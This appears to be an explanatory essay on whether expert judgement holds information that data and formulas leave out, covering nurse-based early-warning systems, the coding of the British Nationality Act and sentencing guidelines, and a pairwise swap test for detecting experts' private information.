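The amount of data in a patient's record can indicate how ill the patient is. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the healthiest class.

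Nurses leave similar traces. A nurse who notices that a patient has become paler or slightly confused may check on him more often. Nurses also write comments, but according to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, other staff rarely look at these. The CONCERN Early Warning System uses machine learning to update a patient's risk score every hour from patterns in nurses' record-keeping, including when and how often they assess the patient.

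In a year-long trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions, to use CONCERN or continue with usual care. NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises new research for doctors, reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital in the CONCERN units and 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. AMIA, the American association for medical informatics, reports a 35.6% reduction in the risk of death. The raw rates imply a reduction of about 42%, so the published figure is presumably adjusted for differences between the units.

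Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* adds that the average stay fell by more than half a day and the risk of sepsis by 7.5%. Staff were also about 25% more likely to move patients to intensive care. The trial was meant to reduce unanticipated transfers of this kind, according to its protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*. Because deaths also fell, the increase may mean that doctors acted sooner on patients who needed help, though some of the transfers may have been unnecessary.

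Because units were assigned at random, the trial is good evidence that the system as a whole saved lives. It is weaker evidence that nurses' concern made the difference, because it compared the system with usual care, not with the same hourly display using only vital signs and laboratory results. Trials of systems based on such measurements have had mixed results.

### When staff change their habits

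The timing of a test predicts survival only because of how doctors decide to order it. Suppose doctors are worried about 100 of 1,000 inpatients and order a 4 a.m. blood count for only those 100. Within three years, 15 of them die, as do 45 of the other 900. A model trained on these records will learn that a 4 a.m. count means a 15% risk of death. If the hospital then starts testing everybody at 4 a.m., the model will predict 150 deaths when only 60 occur. Nothing about the patients has changed, so a haemoglobin result would mean much the same as before, but the model can no longer use the timing of the test to tell the 100 from the 900.

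Such changes are common. Agniel and colleagues cite research showing that financial incentives to screen for depression greatly increased the number of new depression-related diagnoses. They warn that a model built on their data might work only at the two hospitals the data came from, and that such models need updating as practice changes.

CONCERN could face the same problem, because it works only if nurses are concerned and their concern shows in the record. AMIA campaigns to reduce the time that clinicians spend on documentation, and a hospital that succeeded in this would change the pattern of entries that the system uses. Nurses might also respond to the score by making extra entries to get a doctor's attention, or by checking less often on patients whom the system rates as safe. A patient's score could then fall because nurses were checking on him less.

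### What a history means

Many facts in a patient's history are easy to code. Sokol and colleagues describe two patients with identical readings at one moment, one recovering and the other deteriorating. A model that receives only the current readings must give both the same prediction. Earlier readings would help it distinguish them.

The meaning of a patient's or parent's account is harder to code. In the Flemish study, the strongest contextual influence on gut feeling was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. The odds of a gut feeling were about 36 times as high when a parent expressed this concern. The Flemish researchers recorded it as a yes-or-no answer on a form. But the same words may mean something different from a father who rarely brings his child to the doctor than from one who comes every month. The researchers told doctors that a gut feeling might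 arise because a mother seemed more anxious than at previous visits. A doctor must remember how she usually behaves to notice this. Van den Bruel and colleagues cite other research suggesting that gut feelings depend more on knowing what is normal than on knowing the dangerous disease.

Some of this could become data if someone worked out what to ask. Van den Bruel, Bruyninckx and colleagues (2005), in *Signs and symptoms in children with a serious infection*, interviewed parents and doctors of seriously ill children to look for useful signs that might have been missed. Interviews can suggest a new question, but only follow-up can show whether the answers predict anything. There is little evidence so far on parental concern. The review *The Role of Parental Concerns in the Recognition of Sepsis in Children* found only one study with original data on its accuracy, which used the same Flemish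 children. In the later study of children with fever, parents of those with serious bacterial infections expressed this concern more often than other parents did, but it was of little use for prediction.

Doctors can also misread a history. Diarrhoea made the Flemish doctors less likely to have a gut feeling, perhaps because it is common in mild illnesses, although it can be an early symptom of sepsis.

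### Skill that nobody can write down

Thornton claims that no guideline fully settles how it should be followed, and illustrates this with an example from Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 996, 998, 1000, and then 1004, 1008, though all his answers up to 1000 fitted the rule. Most people continue correctly because they react to examples in the same way, not because someone has spelled out every step.

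Thornton sees the same gap in the flow charts that medical handbooks use to teach diagnosis. A chart may list the steps of gathering symptoms, forming hypotheses and testing them, but it does not specify how long to let the patient talk or how many hypotheses to consider. A teacher can suggest three to five, but the doctor must still judge what counts as a separate hypothesis. Thornton concludes that guidelines are useful reminders for people who already have the skill, but cannot replace it.

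Some psychological evidence supports him. *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge* (Luchins, 2012) describes experiments in which people learned to produce valid strings of letters from an invented grammar but could not fully describe its rules. With long practice they could state some of the rules, but people who received those rules without the practice did worse than the original learners.

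Luchins also describes a trial with trainee doctors who were admitting 90% of patients with suspected heart attacks to a coronary care unit. Researchers gave them a card with a formula based on seven findings. The trainees' decisions improved when they had only heard about the card, and remained better after researchers took it away. Apparently they had learned which findings to look for and did not need the arithmetic.

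A machine may still be able to predict an expert's conclusions when nobody can state how the expert reaches them, provided that there are enough recorded examples and the record contains what the expert responds to. The image software learned from examples, without anyone first writing down everything that makes a mole look malignant. The chess computer Deep Blue beat grandmasters by evaluating millions of possible moves, which is not how grandmasters choose theirs.

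Luchins objects that chess has fixed rules and players can see the whole position, while doctors must act without knowing all the rules or all the facts. This is a good reason not to expect perfect medical predictions from a machine, but it doesn't show that doctors will predict better, because they lack the same knowledge. In the comparisons that followed Meehl, doctors usually did no better than a formula.

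Wittgenstein's pupil is a more serious problem for this reply, because a model trained on examples is in much the same position. It may match experts on every case like those it was trained on and then differ from them on a new kind of case, because it need not share the reactions that keep people in agreement. Its inputs can also depend on skilled people, such as the nurse who decides whether an arm bent quickly or slowly. Thornton is therefore right that any formula still depends on uncoded skill. We can't work out from his argument how often the formula will be wrong; we have to test it.

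### The patient's own goals

A well-known definition of evidence-based medicine, which Thornton takes from David Sackett and his co-authors, combines research evidence and clinical expertise with the patient's values, meaning the preferences, concerns and expectations each patient brings. Thornton argues that these values cannot be fully coded as a list of ethical principles, because principles specific enough to guide treatment will sometimes conflict, and the list cannot settle which matters most for a particular patient. Many preferences, such as a strong dislike of sleeping in hospital, are not ethical principles anyway.

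A form can easily record such a preference. Like the values behind the Glasgow-Blatchford cut-off, it affects how high a patient's chance of needing treatment must be to make staying in hospital worthwhile. Suppose a patient with gut bleeding thinks that being at home when she needs urgent treatment would be *k* times as bad as an unnecessary night in hospital. If her chance of needing treatment is *p*, she should stay when *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, or *p* is greater than 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 100, she should stay at any risk above about 1%. If she is caring for a sick husband and puts *k* at 20, the threshold is nearly 5%. At a risk of 3%, she should therefore stay if *k* is 100 but go home if it is 20.

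The arithmetic is easy, but few emergency patients have a value for *k* in mind. A patient may never have thought about the comparison, and her answer may change depending on how the doctor describes the risk, or once she feels better. A model could estimate her preference from what similar patients chose, which might help if she were unconscious and had nobody to speak for her. If she is awake and disagrees with the estimate, the doctor should go by what she says.

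## Which judicial judgements have been coded, and which have not?

Much of the law already takes the form of conditions and consequences, so part of the work of coding a legal decision is often already done. British citizenship, for example, depends mostly on where and when a person was born and who their parents were. The right length for a prison sentence is harder to code because it depends on many things that no statute lists.

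### A statute as a program

In the summer of 1983 a student named Fariba Sadri translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into rules that a computer could run. She had no expert legal help. As Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) explain in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, each rule has one conclusion and a list of conditions. The first section of the Act becomes, in simplified form:

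*x* is a British citizen if *x* was born in the United Kingdom, on or after the day the Act took effect, to a parent who was then a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

The program works backwards from the conclusion. Suppose someone asks whether Peter, born in the United Kingdom on 3 May 1983, is a citizen. He was born after the Act took effect on 1 January 1983, so only the condition about his parents remains. The user enters that Peter's father is William, born in 1952, and the program applies the rules for people born before the Act took effect. William held the older form of citizenship on 31 December 1982 and had the right to live in the country under the Immigration Act 1971. The user had to confirm that right because the program did not contain the 1971 Act. William therefore became a British citizen when the new Act took effect, and Peter was one from birth.

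The whole Act came to about 500 rules, of which the team ran about 150. Some conditions could not be broken down further, such as "good character", "reasonable excuse" and "sufficient knowledge of English", which the Act does not define. The program assumes that such a condition holds and includes it in the answer. For example, it may answer that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character, and a human must then decide whether he is. Rules of thumb drawn from past cases could settle some of these questions, but Sergot and colleagues left them out to keep the program simple.

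They handled official discretion in a similar way. One clause lets the Secretary of State replace a period of twelve months with six years if he "thinks fit" in special circumstances. The team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that applies only if the Secretary of State decides that it should. The program therefore includes the six-year option but cannot decide when it should apply.

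Coding the Act also exposed a gap in it. A newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom is treated as the child of a citizen or settled person unless someone shows otherwise. If the parents later appear and neither is a citizen or settled, the child should logically lose citizenship, but the Act made no provision for this.

The team picked this nationality Act partly because it was largely self-contained and, in 1983, no court had yet interpreted it, which made it easier to code. They stressed that they had mechanised the application of rules and had not tried to simulate legal reasoning in general.

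### Criminal records and the sentencing grid

American sentencing guidelines turn a criminal record into points, as the Public Safety Assessment does, but use them to help set the length of a sentence. *Sentencing by Computer* (Bagaric and Wolf, 2018) lists nineteen American jurisdictions with extensive guidelines, including the federal courts. Most use a grid with the seriousness of the offence on one axis and the offender's criminal history on the other. The history depends mainly on how many earlier convictions the offender has, how serious they were and how long ago they happened.

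Suppose two men commit the same federal offence, at level 15. One has no earlier convictions, and the grid gives him 18 to 24 months in prison. The other has 13 criminal history points, and his range is 41 to 51 months. Even if the judge chooses the top of the first range and the bottom of the second, the second man's record adds 17 months to his sentence. The judge's discretion within each range is smaller, at six months for the first man and ten for the second.

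Federal judges originally had to sentence within the range unless the guidelines allowed an exception. In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because judges were finding facts that raised the mandatory range, and it made the guidelines advisory. A judge must still calculate the correct range and consider it, but may sentence outside it. By 2016, just under half of federal sentences fell within the range. An appeal court may presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable, and must defer to the trial judge's decision even when the sentence is outside it. *Booker* therefore changed only the last of the four steps, the choice of action, and left the coding and combining as they were.

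Even a binding grid leaves an important judgement to prosecutors. Thomsen (2020) points out in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, a defence of automated sentencing, that prosecutors can often charge the same conduct as any of several offences with very different penalties. The charge helps determine which row of the grid applies, and nobody codes the prosecutor's reasons for choosing that charge.

### "Reasonable" and "substantial"

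Words like these have open texture. They mostly resist coding for the third of the five reasons a factor can be missing, which is that people can describe the facts but disagree about how to classify them. Suppose a law increases the sentence for an assault that causes "substantial" harm. Two judges may agree that the victim missed three weeks of work and still disagree about whether that is substantial.

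A legislature could end the disagreement by defining substantial harm as at least 15 working days lost. Clerks could then apply the rule using an employer's records. But the rule would exclude a victim who went back to work in severe pain after 14 days, and include one who took a fifteenth day off to be safe. Choosing 15 days over 10 or 20 is also a question of value, so it falls under the fifth reason. Parliament could similarly replace "sufficient knowledge of English" in the Nationality Act with a pass in a particular test. A test to replace "reasonable excuse" is harder to imagine, because people keep producing new excuses.

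*Justice by Algorithm* (2023), an article on the limits of AI in sentencing, points out that a judge who applies sentencing guidelines must still decide whether something about the case counts as a mitigating factor.

### Credibility

Bagaric and Wolf want computers to set sentences, but they accept that deciding whether to believe a witness requires human judgement. They think sentencing mostly avoids this problem, because by then the prosecution and defence have usually agreed on the facts or the judge has settled them. After a conviction at trial, the judge works out the relevant facts from the evidence. If the offender pleaded guilty but the two sides cannot agree on a sentence, the judge may have to settle the facts at a hearing. Either way, the computer would calculate the sentence only afterwards.

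This separates the steps, but the sentence still depends on which witnesses the judge believes. Suppose a man stabs someone in a fight. One witness says he brought the knife with him, and another says he picked it up from a table. The judge believes the first witness, so the computer receives "planned" as a fact and adds time to the sentence. If the judge believed the wrong witness, the added time is a mistake too, and the calculation shows no sign that the fact was in doubt.

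The first two of the five reasons apply directly, because nobody in the courtroom observed what happened and a judge may find a witness convincing without being able to say why. The third also applies if different judges would believe different witnesses. A recording of the testimony would preserve what the judge saw and heard, but a formula would also need a known outcome to predict. Einhorn could check his pathologists' ratings against how long the patients lived, whereas a court seldom learns later which witness told the truth. A model trained on judges' findings would predict which witnesses judges believe, and those may not be the honest ones.

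### Remorse

A judge may justify a sentence near the legal maximum partly by noting that the offender showed no sign of remorse. She can't observe remorse directly, so she infers it from an apology, a tone of voice or what the offender has done since the crime. She may be unable to describe what persuaded her (the second reason), and a colleague who watched the same apology may not have been persuaded (the third). Even if they agreed that the remorse was genuine, no later event could show how many months it should take off the sentence (the fifth).

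Some outward signs of remorse are easy to record. In the scheme that Bagaric and Wolf propose, a guilty plea can reduce a sentence by up to 25%, and so can returning stolen property. But they justify the reduction for a plea by the time and money it saves the courts, and the reduction for returning property by the benefit to the victim. An offender could earn both without regretting anything, for example if he pleaded guilty and returned the property only because the evidence against him was overwhelming.

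If a court measured remorse by such acts, it would also give offenders a reason to perform them. Once every defendant knows that a written apology takes two months off a sentence, nearly everyone will write one, and the apologies will no longer distinguish the remorseful from the rest. Predictions based on when doctors order tests also become less reliable when behaviour changes, but defendants, unlike the doctors, have a direct interest in the result.

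### Proportionality

A sentence is proportionate if its severity fits the seriousness of the crime. Elizabeth Tiarks, a lecturer in criminal law and former barrister, gives the example of an offender who seriously injured someone with a hammer. The Crown Court imposed a three-year community order with supervision and mental health treatment. The Court of Appeal replaced it with five years in prison. According to *AI be the judge* (Freiberger, 2024), the judges disagreed about what the sentence was meant to achieve, which affected what each considered proportionate. The law lists five purposes of sentencing, including punishment and rehabilitation, and lets the judge decide how much weight to give each.

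Proportionality is the clearest example of the fifth reason, because better records would not have settled this disagreement. Maths for Justice, an online study group that included Tiarks, looked for a way to build fairness into a sentencing algorithm. Lawyers explain fairness largely through proportionality and consistency, and the group found no ready way to translate either into a form an algorithm could use. It recommended approaching the concepts from several angles, reviewing any future algorithm often and always allowing an appeal to a human.

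Consistency requires treating similar cases alike, so courts must decide which differences count. Courts usually treat drunkenness, for example, as making a crime worse, but it can also suggest that the offender was less responsible. A clerk could easily record that the offender was drunk. However, the crude formulas that Dawes defended work only if each fact counts in the right direction, and judges may not agree on which way drunkenness should count.

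The group also faced a practical difficulty. English probation officers used to write broad reports on offenders before sentencing, but Tiarks says that most are now short forms, and that a computed risk score often appears with little context. Some of the information a future algorithm would need is therefore missing for the fourth reason, the cost of recording it.

### Instinctive synthesis

Australian courts treat the number of competing considerations in sentencing as a reason not to calculate a sentence. Their approach is called "instinctive synthesis", a phrase from *R v Williscroft*, a 1975 Victorian judgment. In *Markarian v The Queen* (2005), the High Court of Australia rejected the rival two-step method, in which a judge sets a starting figure and then adjusts it.

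The court had set out its main argument in *Wong v The Queen* (2001). A judge must consider all the circumstances of the offence and the offender, and attaching numbers to only some of them distorts the balance. For example, a judge who must take a quarter off the sentence for a guilty plea, but has no figure for a difficult childhood, may give the plea too much weight because it has a number. On this view no single sentence is correct, so reasonable judges can differ within a range, and an appeal court steps in only if a sentence is manifestly excessive or inadequate. In *Barbaro v The Queen* (2014) the High Court went further and barred prosecutors from telling the judge what range they think suitable, because this would wrongly suggest that sentencing is a mathematical exercise.

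Some Australian judges have been scathing about the method. One described it as little more than plucking figures out of the air. Justice Kirby wrote in *Markarian* that it encourages the belief that judges acquire a mystical instinct for the right sentence when they are appointed. Bagaric supports judicial discretion in most areas of law, but argues that in sentencing it is so broad that the results are arbitrary.

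In *Hili v The Queen* (2010), the High Court answered the charge of inconsistency by holding that judges must apply the same principles consistently but need not arrive at the same numbers. It also considered tables and graphs of past sentences useless to a judge, because the length of a sentence doesn't reveal the reasons for it. Bagaric replies that offenders, victims and the public care mainly about the sentence itself. He adds that judges cannot apply principles consistently when there are hundreds of considerations and each judge decides how much weight to give each one.

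His second reply is stronger. Suppose two judges give three years and five years for similar robberies, and both list the same factors. An appeal court cannot tell from their stated reasons whether the gap comes from different views about punishment, from carelessness or from the offender's appearance, so it cannot correct a bias. The two-step method only partly solves this problem. It makes the adjustments visible, but the starting figure can be as unexplained as an instinctive sentence, as the High Court pointed out in *Markarian*.

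Numerical guidelines have not ended inconsistency either. Bagaric and Wolf cite a study of federal judges in Boston in which the three most lenient gave average sentences of 25.5 months or less, and two others gave more than twice as much. In Dallas, judges' median sentences ranged from 60 to 121.5 months. Some of these gaps may exist because some judges happened to receive more serious cases.

### Two proposals for sentencing by algorithm

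Bagaric and Wolf would publish a standard penalty for each offence and a fixed percentage for each factor that raises or lowers it. They give the maximum effect of each factor and propose that the computer use half of it. Their standard penalty for robbery with a weapon is two years. Suppose the robber planned the crime carefully (up to 10% more), pleaded guilty (up to 25% less) and returned the money (up to 25% less). If the adjustments simply add up, the result is:

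24 months × (1 + 0.05 − 0.125 − 0.125) = 19.2 months

Anyone could check this calculation, and robbers whose cases had the same facts would receive the same sentence. But using half the maximum turns matters of degree into yes-or-no questions. A man who confesses on the day of his arrest gets the same 12.5% as one who pleads guilty on the morning of the trial. The computer could use a finer scale, but then someone would have to grade each plea.

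The figures also depend on contested values. The federal range for robbery with a weapon is 46 to 162 months, depending on the details and the offender's record, so the proposed penalty is about half the low end of that range. Bagaric and Wolf arrived at it by rejecting deterrence as a purpose of sentencing and mostly reserving prison for serious sexual and violent offenders. Someone who rejects those views could accept their method and fill in very different numbers.

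Chiao (2018), in *Predicting Proportionality*, avoids choosing the weights by proposing an algorithm that would predict what judges in a particular jurisdiction would regard as a proportionate sentence. He suggests making the prediction advisory. The algorithm would predict judges' opinions, unlike a risk score, which predicts offenders' behaviour. He objects that adding up separate factors presumes too much about how moral judgement works, because the same fact can count differently in different combinations. A predictive model could learn, for example, that judges treat drunkenness as making an assault worse but sometimes as excusing a minor theft, provided they do so with some regularity.

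This proposal works only if past sentences deserve to be copied. Thomsen compares the task with forecasting rain. A forecaster can check old records to see whether it rained, but no court record shows whether a sentence was just. He believes that current systems punish too harshly, and concludes that a model trained on their decisions would at best reproduce the injustice more efficiently. Past sentences may also be biased. Bagaric and Wolf cite a federal study which found that black offenders received prison terms about 5–10% longer than white offenders for similar crimes between 2005 and 2012. A model trained on such sentences might learn part of that gap from facts associated with race, even if its training data omitted race itself.

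Chiao's algorithm could still be useful if the main problem is that judges differ from one another. It would show a judge about to give five years that her colleagues would probably give three, though not that three is right, and she might ignore the prediction. Chiao notes that an earlier Canadian effort to give judges systematic information about sentences failed because they took little interest in it.

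### A field that needs a judge

A common objection to both proposals is that every case is unique. Thomsen answers that although every case has countless features, such as the colour of the offender's hair, only those that a theory of just punishment picks out should affect the sentence. Nobody needs to list every possible mitigating circumstance in advance, because the form can include a field for "mitigating circumstances" and the algorithm can give it a fixed weight.

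But the algorithm can't fill in the field. A judge has to hear the case and decide whether anything in it is mitigating. Thomsen concedes this, and cannot imagine a plausible system without substantial involvement from judges. His version of automated sentencing therefore resembles what Sawyer recommended to clinicians, with the expert supplying the judgements and the formula combining them.

This weakens the claim that an algorithm would remove inconsistency and bias. In Bagaric and Wolf's scheme, unusually severe suffering from a punishment takes up to 50% off the sentence, which in practice means 25%. Suppose two judges disagree about whether prison would be exceptionally hard for a robber with a chronic illness. One applies the discount and sentences him to 18 months, while the other doesn't and sentences him to 24. Prejudice could influence that decision as easily as it could influence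 an instinctive sentence. However, the algorithm limits the effect of the disagreement to six months and shows where it arose, which instinctive synthesis cannot do.

### Who condemns the offender

*Justice by Algorithm* raises an objection that would apply even if the program's sentences were as good as a judge's. In its example, Judge Judy considers each case and decides for herself, while Judge Joe always follows a program that performs exactly as well as she does. When Judy gives one offender a longer sentence than another, she expresses the view that his crime was worse. Joe expresses no such view, because he has not considered what either offender did. He is responsible for choosing to rely on the program, but the individual sentences do not reflect his reasons or values.

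The article draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg to explain why this matters. If nobody condemns a serious crime, the law may appear to condone it, and victims may doubt that their community takes their rights seriously. A private citizen's anger isn't enough, because the condemnation must come from somebody with the standing to speak for the community. The article therefore proposes a principle of "meaningful public control", under which people who act on the public's behalf must remain morally responsible for every sentencing decision.

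Judges could satisfy the principle by treating the program's answer as one consideration among others, as long as they understood the reasons for it and did not simply defer to it. The program's designers could instead exercise the control, provided they answer to the public. A published table of weights that a legislature had debated and adopted would probably meet this condition. A model that learned its weights from past sentences would have more difficulty meeting it, since nobody chose those weights. COMPAS, a risk score that some American judges consult, has a different problem, because a private company developed it and keeps its workings secret.

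The argument will not persuade someone who thinks that sentences exist only to prevent crime. It also assumes that the state is entitled to condemn, which the philosopher Tommie Shelby doubts when the state shares responsibility for the conditions that led to the crime. But even for those who reject its basis, the principle has the practical advantage that someone must always explain a sentence that is too harsh.

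Public control can also make sentences harsher. Thomsen defends automated sentencing in principle but concludes that governments perhaps should not attempt it, because politicians might misuse it to satisfy demands for severe punishment. Bagaric and Wolf expect that designing an algorithm will prompt milder and more rational laws, but they also blame sentencing grids for much of the growth in American imprisonment, which gives reason to doubt their prediction. A legislature can raise a number in a sentencing table as easily as lower it, and the change applies to every offender whose case fits that row.

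## How can one test whether experts know something the data leave out?

When experts disagree with a formula, they may know something it leaves out, or they may just be inconsistent. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had distinguished between these explanations. Alur and colleagues have since devised a statistical test for whether experts use information that a formula does not receive. They have tried it on emergency doctors' decisions about which patients with gut bleeding to admit. The test can detect such information even when the experts are less accurate than the formula.

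### Why accuracy does not settle the question

Alur and colleagues use a small mathematical model to show why comparing accuracy isn't enough. An outcome Y depends on a recorded fact X, an unrecorded factor U and chance:

Y = X + U + noise

X can be anything from −2 to 2 and U anything from −1 to 1, with all values equally likely. An algorithm receives only X, and its best prediction is X itself. An expert observes both X and U but uses them crudely. She counts X as 1 if it is positive and −1 if it is negative, does the same with U, and adds the two. She is also somewhat inconsistent, so her predictions contain random noise.

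Suppose X is 1.5 and U is −0.5, so Y is 1 on average. The algorithm predicts 1.5. The expert, leaving aside her inconsistency, predicts 0. She is right that U lowers the outcome, but her prediction is further from 1 than the algorithm's. Over many cases, the algorithm's average squared error is 1.33 and hers is 2.67. Rescaling her predictions to fit the outcomes as closely as possible reduces her error only to 1.92.

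Suppose a second expert uses X in the same crude way and is just as inconsistent, but ignores U completely. His average squared error is also 2.67, so we can't tell the two experts apart by their accuracy. But only the first expert has information that could improve the algorithm, whose error could fall from 1.33 to 1.08 if it also received the sign of U.

### Swapping decisions between identical cases

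The test assumes that the expert knows nothing relevant beyond the recorded data, X, and checks whether the outcomes are consistent with that assumption. Formally, the null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction and the outcome are independent given X. Suppose 100 patients have identical records and a doctor admits 60 of them. If half of each group turn out to need hospital care, 30 of the 60 he admitted and 20 of the 40 he sent home, his decisions add no information to the record. If the numbers are 45 of the 60 and 5 of the 40, he has probably noticed something that is not in the record.

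Real data rarely contain 100 identical patients, so the test works with pairs:

1. Pair up cases that have identical inputs.
2. Add up the experts' errors in these cases. (Statisticians call the total the loss.)
3. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the experts' two decisions, leaving the outcomes where they are. Then add up the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, and see how often the shuffled decisions do as well as the real ones.

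If the experts know nothing beyond the inputs, the real arrangement is like another random shuffle and could rank anywhere among the others. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles do as well as the real arrangement, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test doesn't require a model of how the experts think. It also doesn't require choosing an algorithm to compare them with, because any algorithm that receives only these inputs must treat the two cases in a pair alike. A positive result therefore applies to all such algorithms.

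With yes-or-no decisions, most swaps don't change the number of errors. A swap does so only if the doctor admitted one patient and sent the other home, and only one of them needed care. If he admitted the right one, the swap adds two errors, a missed patient and an unnecessary admission. If he admitted the wrong one, it removes one error of each kind. Because the swap always adds or removes both kinds together, the result doesn't depend on how much worse one thinks it is to miss a patient than to admit one unnecessarily.

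### The emergency-room study

Alur and colleagues used the records of 3,617 patients with gut bleeding who came to three hospitals in one American health system between 2014 and 2018. They treated each admission as a prediction of a bad outcome, defined as urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, death within 30 days, or a return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. About 42% of patients had a bad outcome. The table compares the doctors with rules that admit everyone above a given Glasgow-Blatchford Score.

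| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Bad outcomes: share admitted | No bad outcome: share sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A hospital that considered only accuracy might replace the doctors' decisions, which are right 55% of the time, with a cut-off of 1, which is right 60% of the time. It might even choose a cut-off of 7, which is the most accurate of all but would send home more than a quarter of the patients who went on to have a bad outcome.

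The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on the score's nine inputs. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made the decisions worse in 42 pairs and better in 2, and made no difference in the other 956. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine inputs, we would expect about 22 of each. A split this lopsided in the doctors' favour would happen by luck alone about once in 18 billion tries. With 100 pairs, the split was 5 to 1, which was not quite conclusive.

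So the doctors almost certainly knew something that the score's inputs leave out. It is less clear how much this knowledge helped, because the result rests on 44 pairs. In most of the other pairs, the doctors admitted both patients or the two patients had the same outcome.

The doctors' extra information may also be just the exact measurements, which the score groups into bands. The score puts haemoglobin readings of 10.1 and 11.9 in the same band for a woman, but a doctor sees the actual numbers. To check whether this explained the result, Alur and colleagues paired patients again using the original measurements. No two patients matched exactly, so they paired the most similar ones. Swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair made the decisions worse in 36 of 1,000 pairs and better in 6. The doctors therefore seem to have used more than the exact measurements, though the evidence is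 weaker because the paired patients were not identical.

### When no two cases are identical

If the paired patients' records differ even slightly, the test can wrongly suggest that a doctor used information missing from the data. For example, a doctor may admit one patient only because her blood pressure is slightly lower than the other's. Swapping the two decisions would then make the doctor's choices look worse, even though the reason for them was in the record.

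Alur and colleagues calculate how large this risk can be. Suppose the experts really have no extra information. For identical cases, the two decisions in a pair are then equally likely to fall either way round. Let ε be the largest departure from that 50% chance in any pair. With *L* pairs, *K* shuffles and a significance threshold of α, the chance of a false alarm is at most:

α + (1 − (1 − ε)^*L*) + 1/(*K* + 1)

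With a threshold of 5%, 1,000 shuffles and identical pairs, the limit on the test's false-positive rate is about 5%. If the pairs differ slightly, so that ε is 0.001, the limit rises to about 15% with 100 pairs and 68% with 1,000. These are worst cases, but in one simulation the test wrongly detected private information every time. The expert had used only three recorded inputs, and the researchers had paired up all 500 cases.

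Using fewer, closer pairs avoids this but makes real expertise harder to detect. Suppose an expert has to say which of two identical-looking cases will turn out badly. In the simulations, 1,200 cases were enough to detect her knowledge 80% of the time if she was right in about 60% of pairs. With 200 cases, she had to be right in about 75%. Close matches are easier to find with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score because it has only nine inputs, most of them coarse, but they would be scarce with a full medical record, which has many more entries.

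Another approach is to train one model on the recorded inputs and a second on the same inputs plus the expert's decision, then see which predicts better. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes a check of this kind. The approach needs no matching pairs, but it can mislead if the first model has not learned all it could from the inputs, because the expert's decision may then improve predictions only by supplying what that model missed.

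### Groups that no model can tell apart

Even a clear positive result doesn't show which patients benefit from a doctor's judgement. A sample of 2,893 of the hospital patients divides into 669 groups with identical values for the nine inputs, and most groups contain only a handful of patients. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) and *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) therefore use larger groups. Patients in the same group can have different inputs, as long as no model in a chosen class can predict which of them will have the outcome.

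To define such a group, they use covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. A group is indistinguishable if, for every model *f* in the class,

|Cov(*f*(X), Y)| ≤ α within the group

where α is now a small tolerance. An algorithm first divides all patients into groups like this. Within each group, the method then predicts the outcome from the expert's judgement alone. If the judgement is unrelated to the outcome in some group, it gets no weight, and everyone in that group receives the group's average risk.

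Suppose a group has 100 patients, 50 of them ill, and no model can do better than giving everyone a 50% risk, which has an average squared error of 0.25. A doctor flags 50 patients, and 40 of them are ill, compared with 10 of the other 50. Predicting 80% for the patients she flagged and 20% for the others cuts the error to 0.16. The two papers prove that the improvement over any model in the class is at least four times the squared covariance between judgement and outcome, minus 2α. The covariance here is 0.15, and 4 × 0.15² is 0.09, which equals the improvement in this example.

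The guarantee covers only models in the chosen class. If that class is very simple, an expert may add something by applying a more complicated rule to the same data, even if she knows nothing that the data leave out.

### Radiologists, photographs and the emergency room again

For example, Alur and colleagues compared three radiologists with eight leading models at spotting a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the models. But all eight models classified the same 148 X-rays as showing the condition, though some did not. Among these 148, the first radiologist correctly classified 42.9% of the X-rays without the condition and 84.0% of those with it.

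The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they had no private information. They read the image in a way that these eight models did not, but a better model might learn to. The study also took the majority verdict of five other radiologists as the truth, which favours radiologists if they tend to make the same mistakes.

Letting a radiologist decide these 148 cases would not clearly help either. The published percentages correspond to 106 patients with the condition and 42 without, so the first radiologist would correct 18 of the models' false alarms but miss 17 patients whom the models caught.

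People in another experiment looked at photographs of teams who had tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each team had succeeded. Models made the same guess from 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The best model was right 72.2% of the time, and the best group of people was right 67.3% of the time. Even so, people's guesses helped to predict success within every group of photographs that a class of simple decision trees could not tell apart. People may have noticed expressions or postures that were visible in the photographs but not included in the 33 features.

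For the emergency patients, Alur and colleagues used decision trees that sorted each patient by at most three questions about the nine inputs and the score. This gave seven groups instead of 669. The doctors' decisions were still informative within groups, but adding them to the predictions for 724 new patients reduced the average squared error only from 0.1442 to 0.1362, a difference that could be due to chance.

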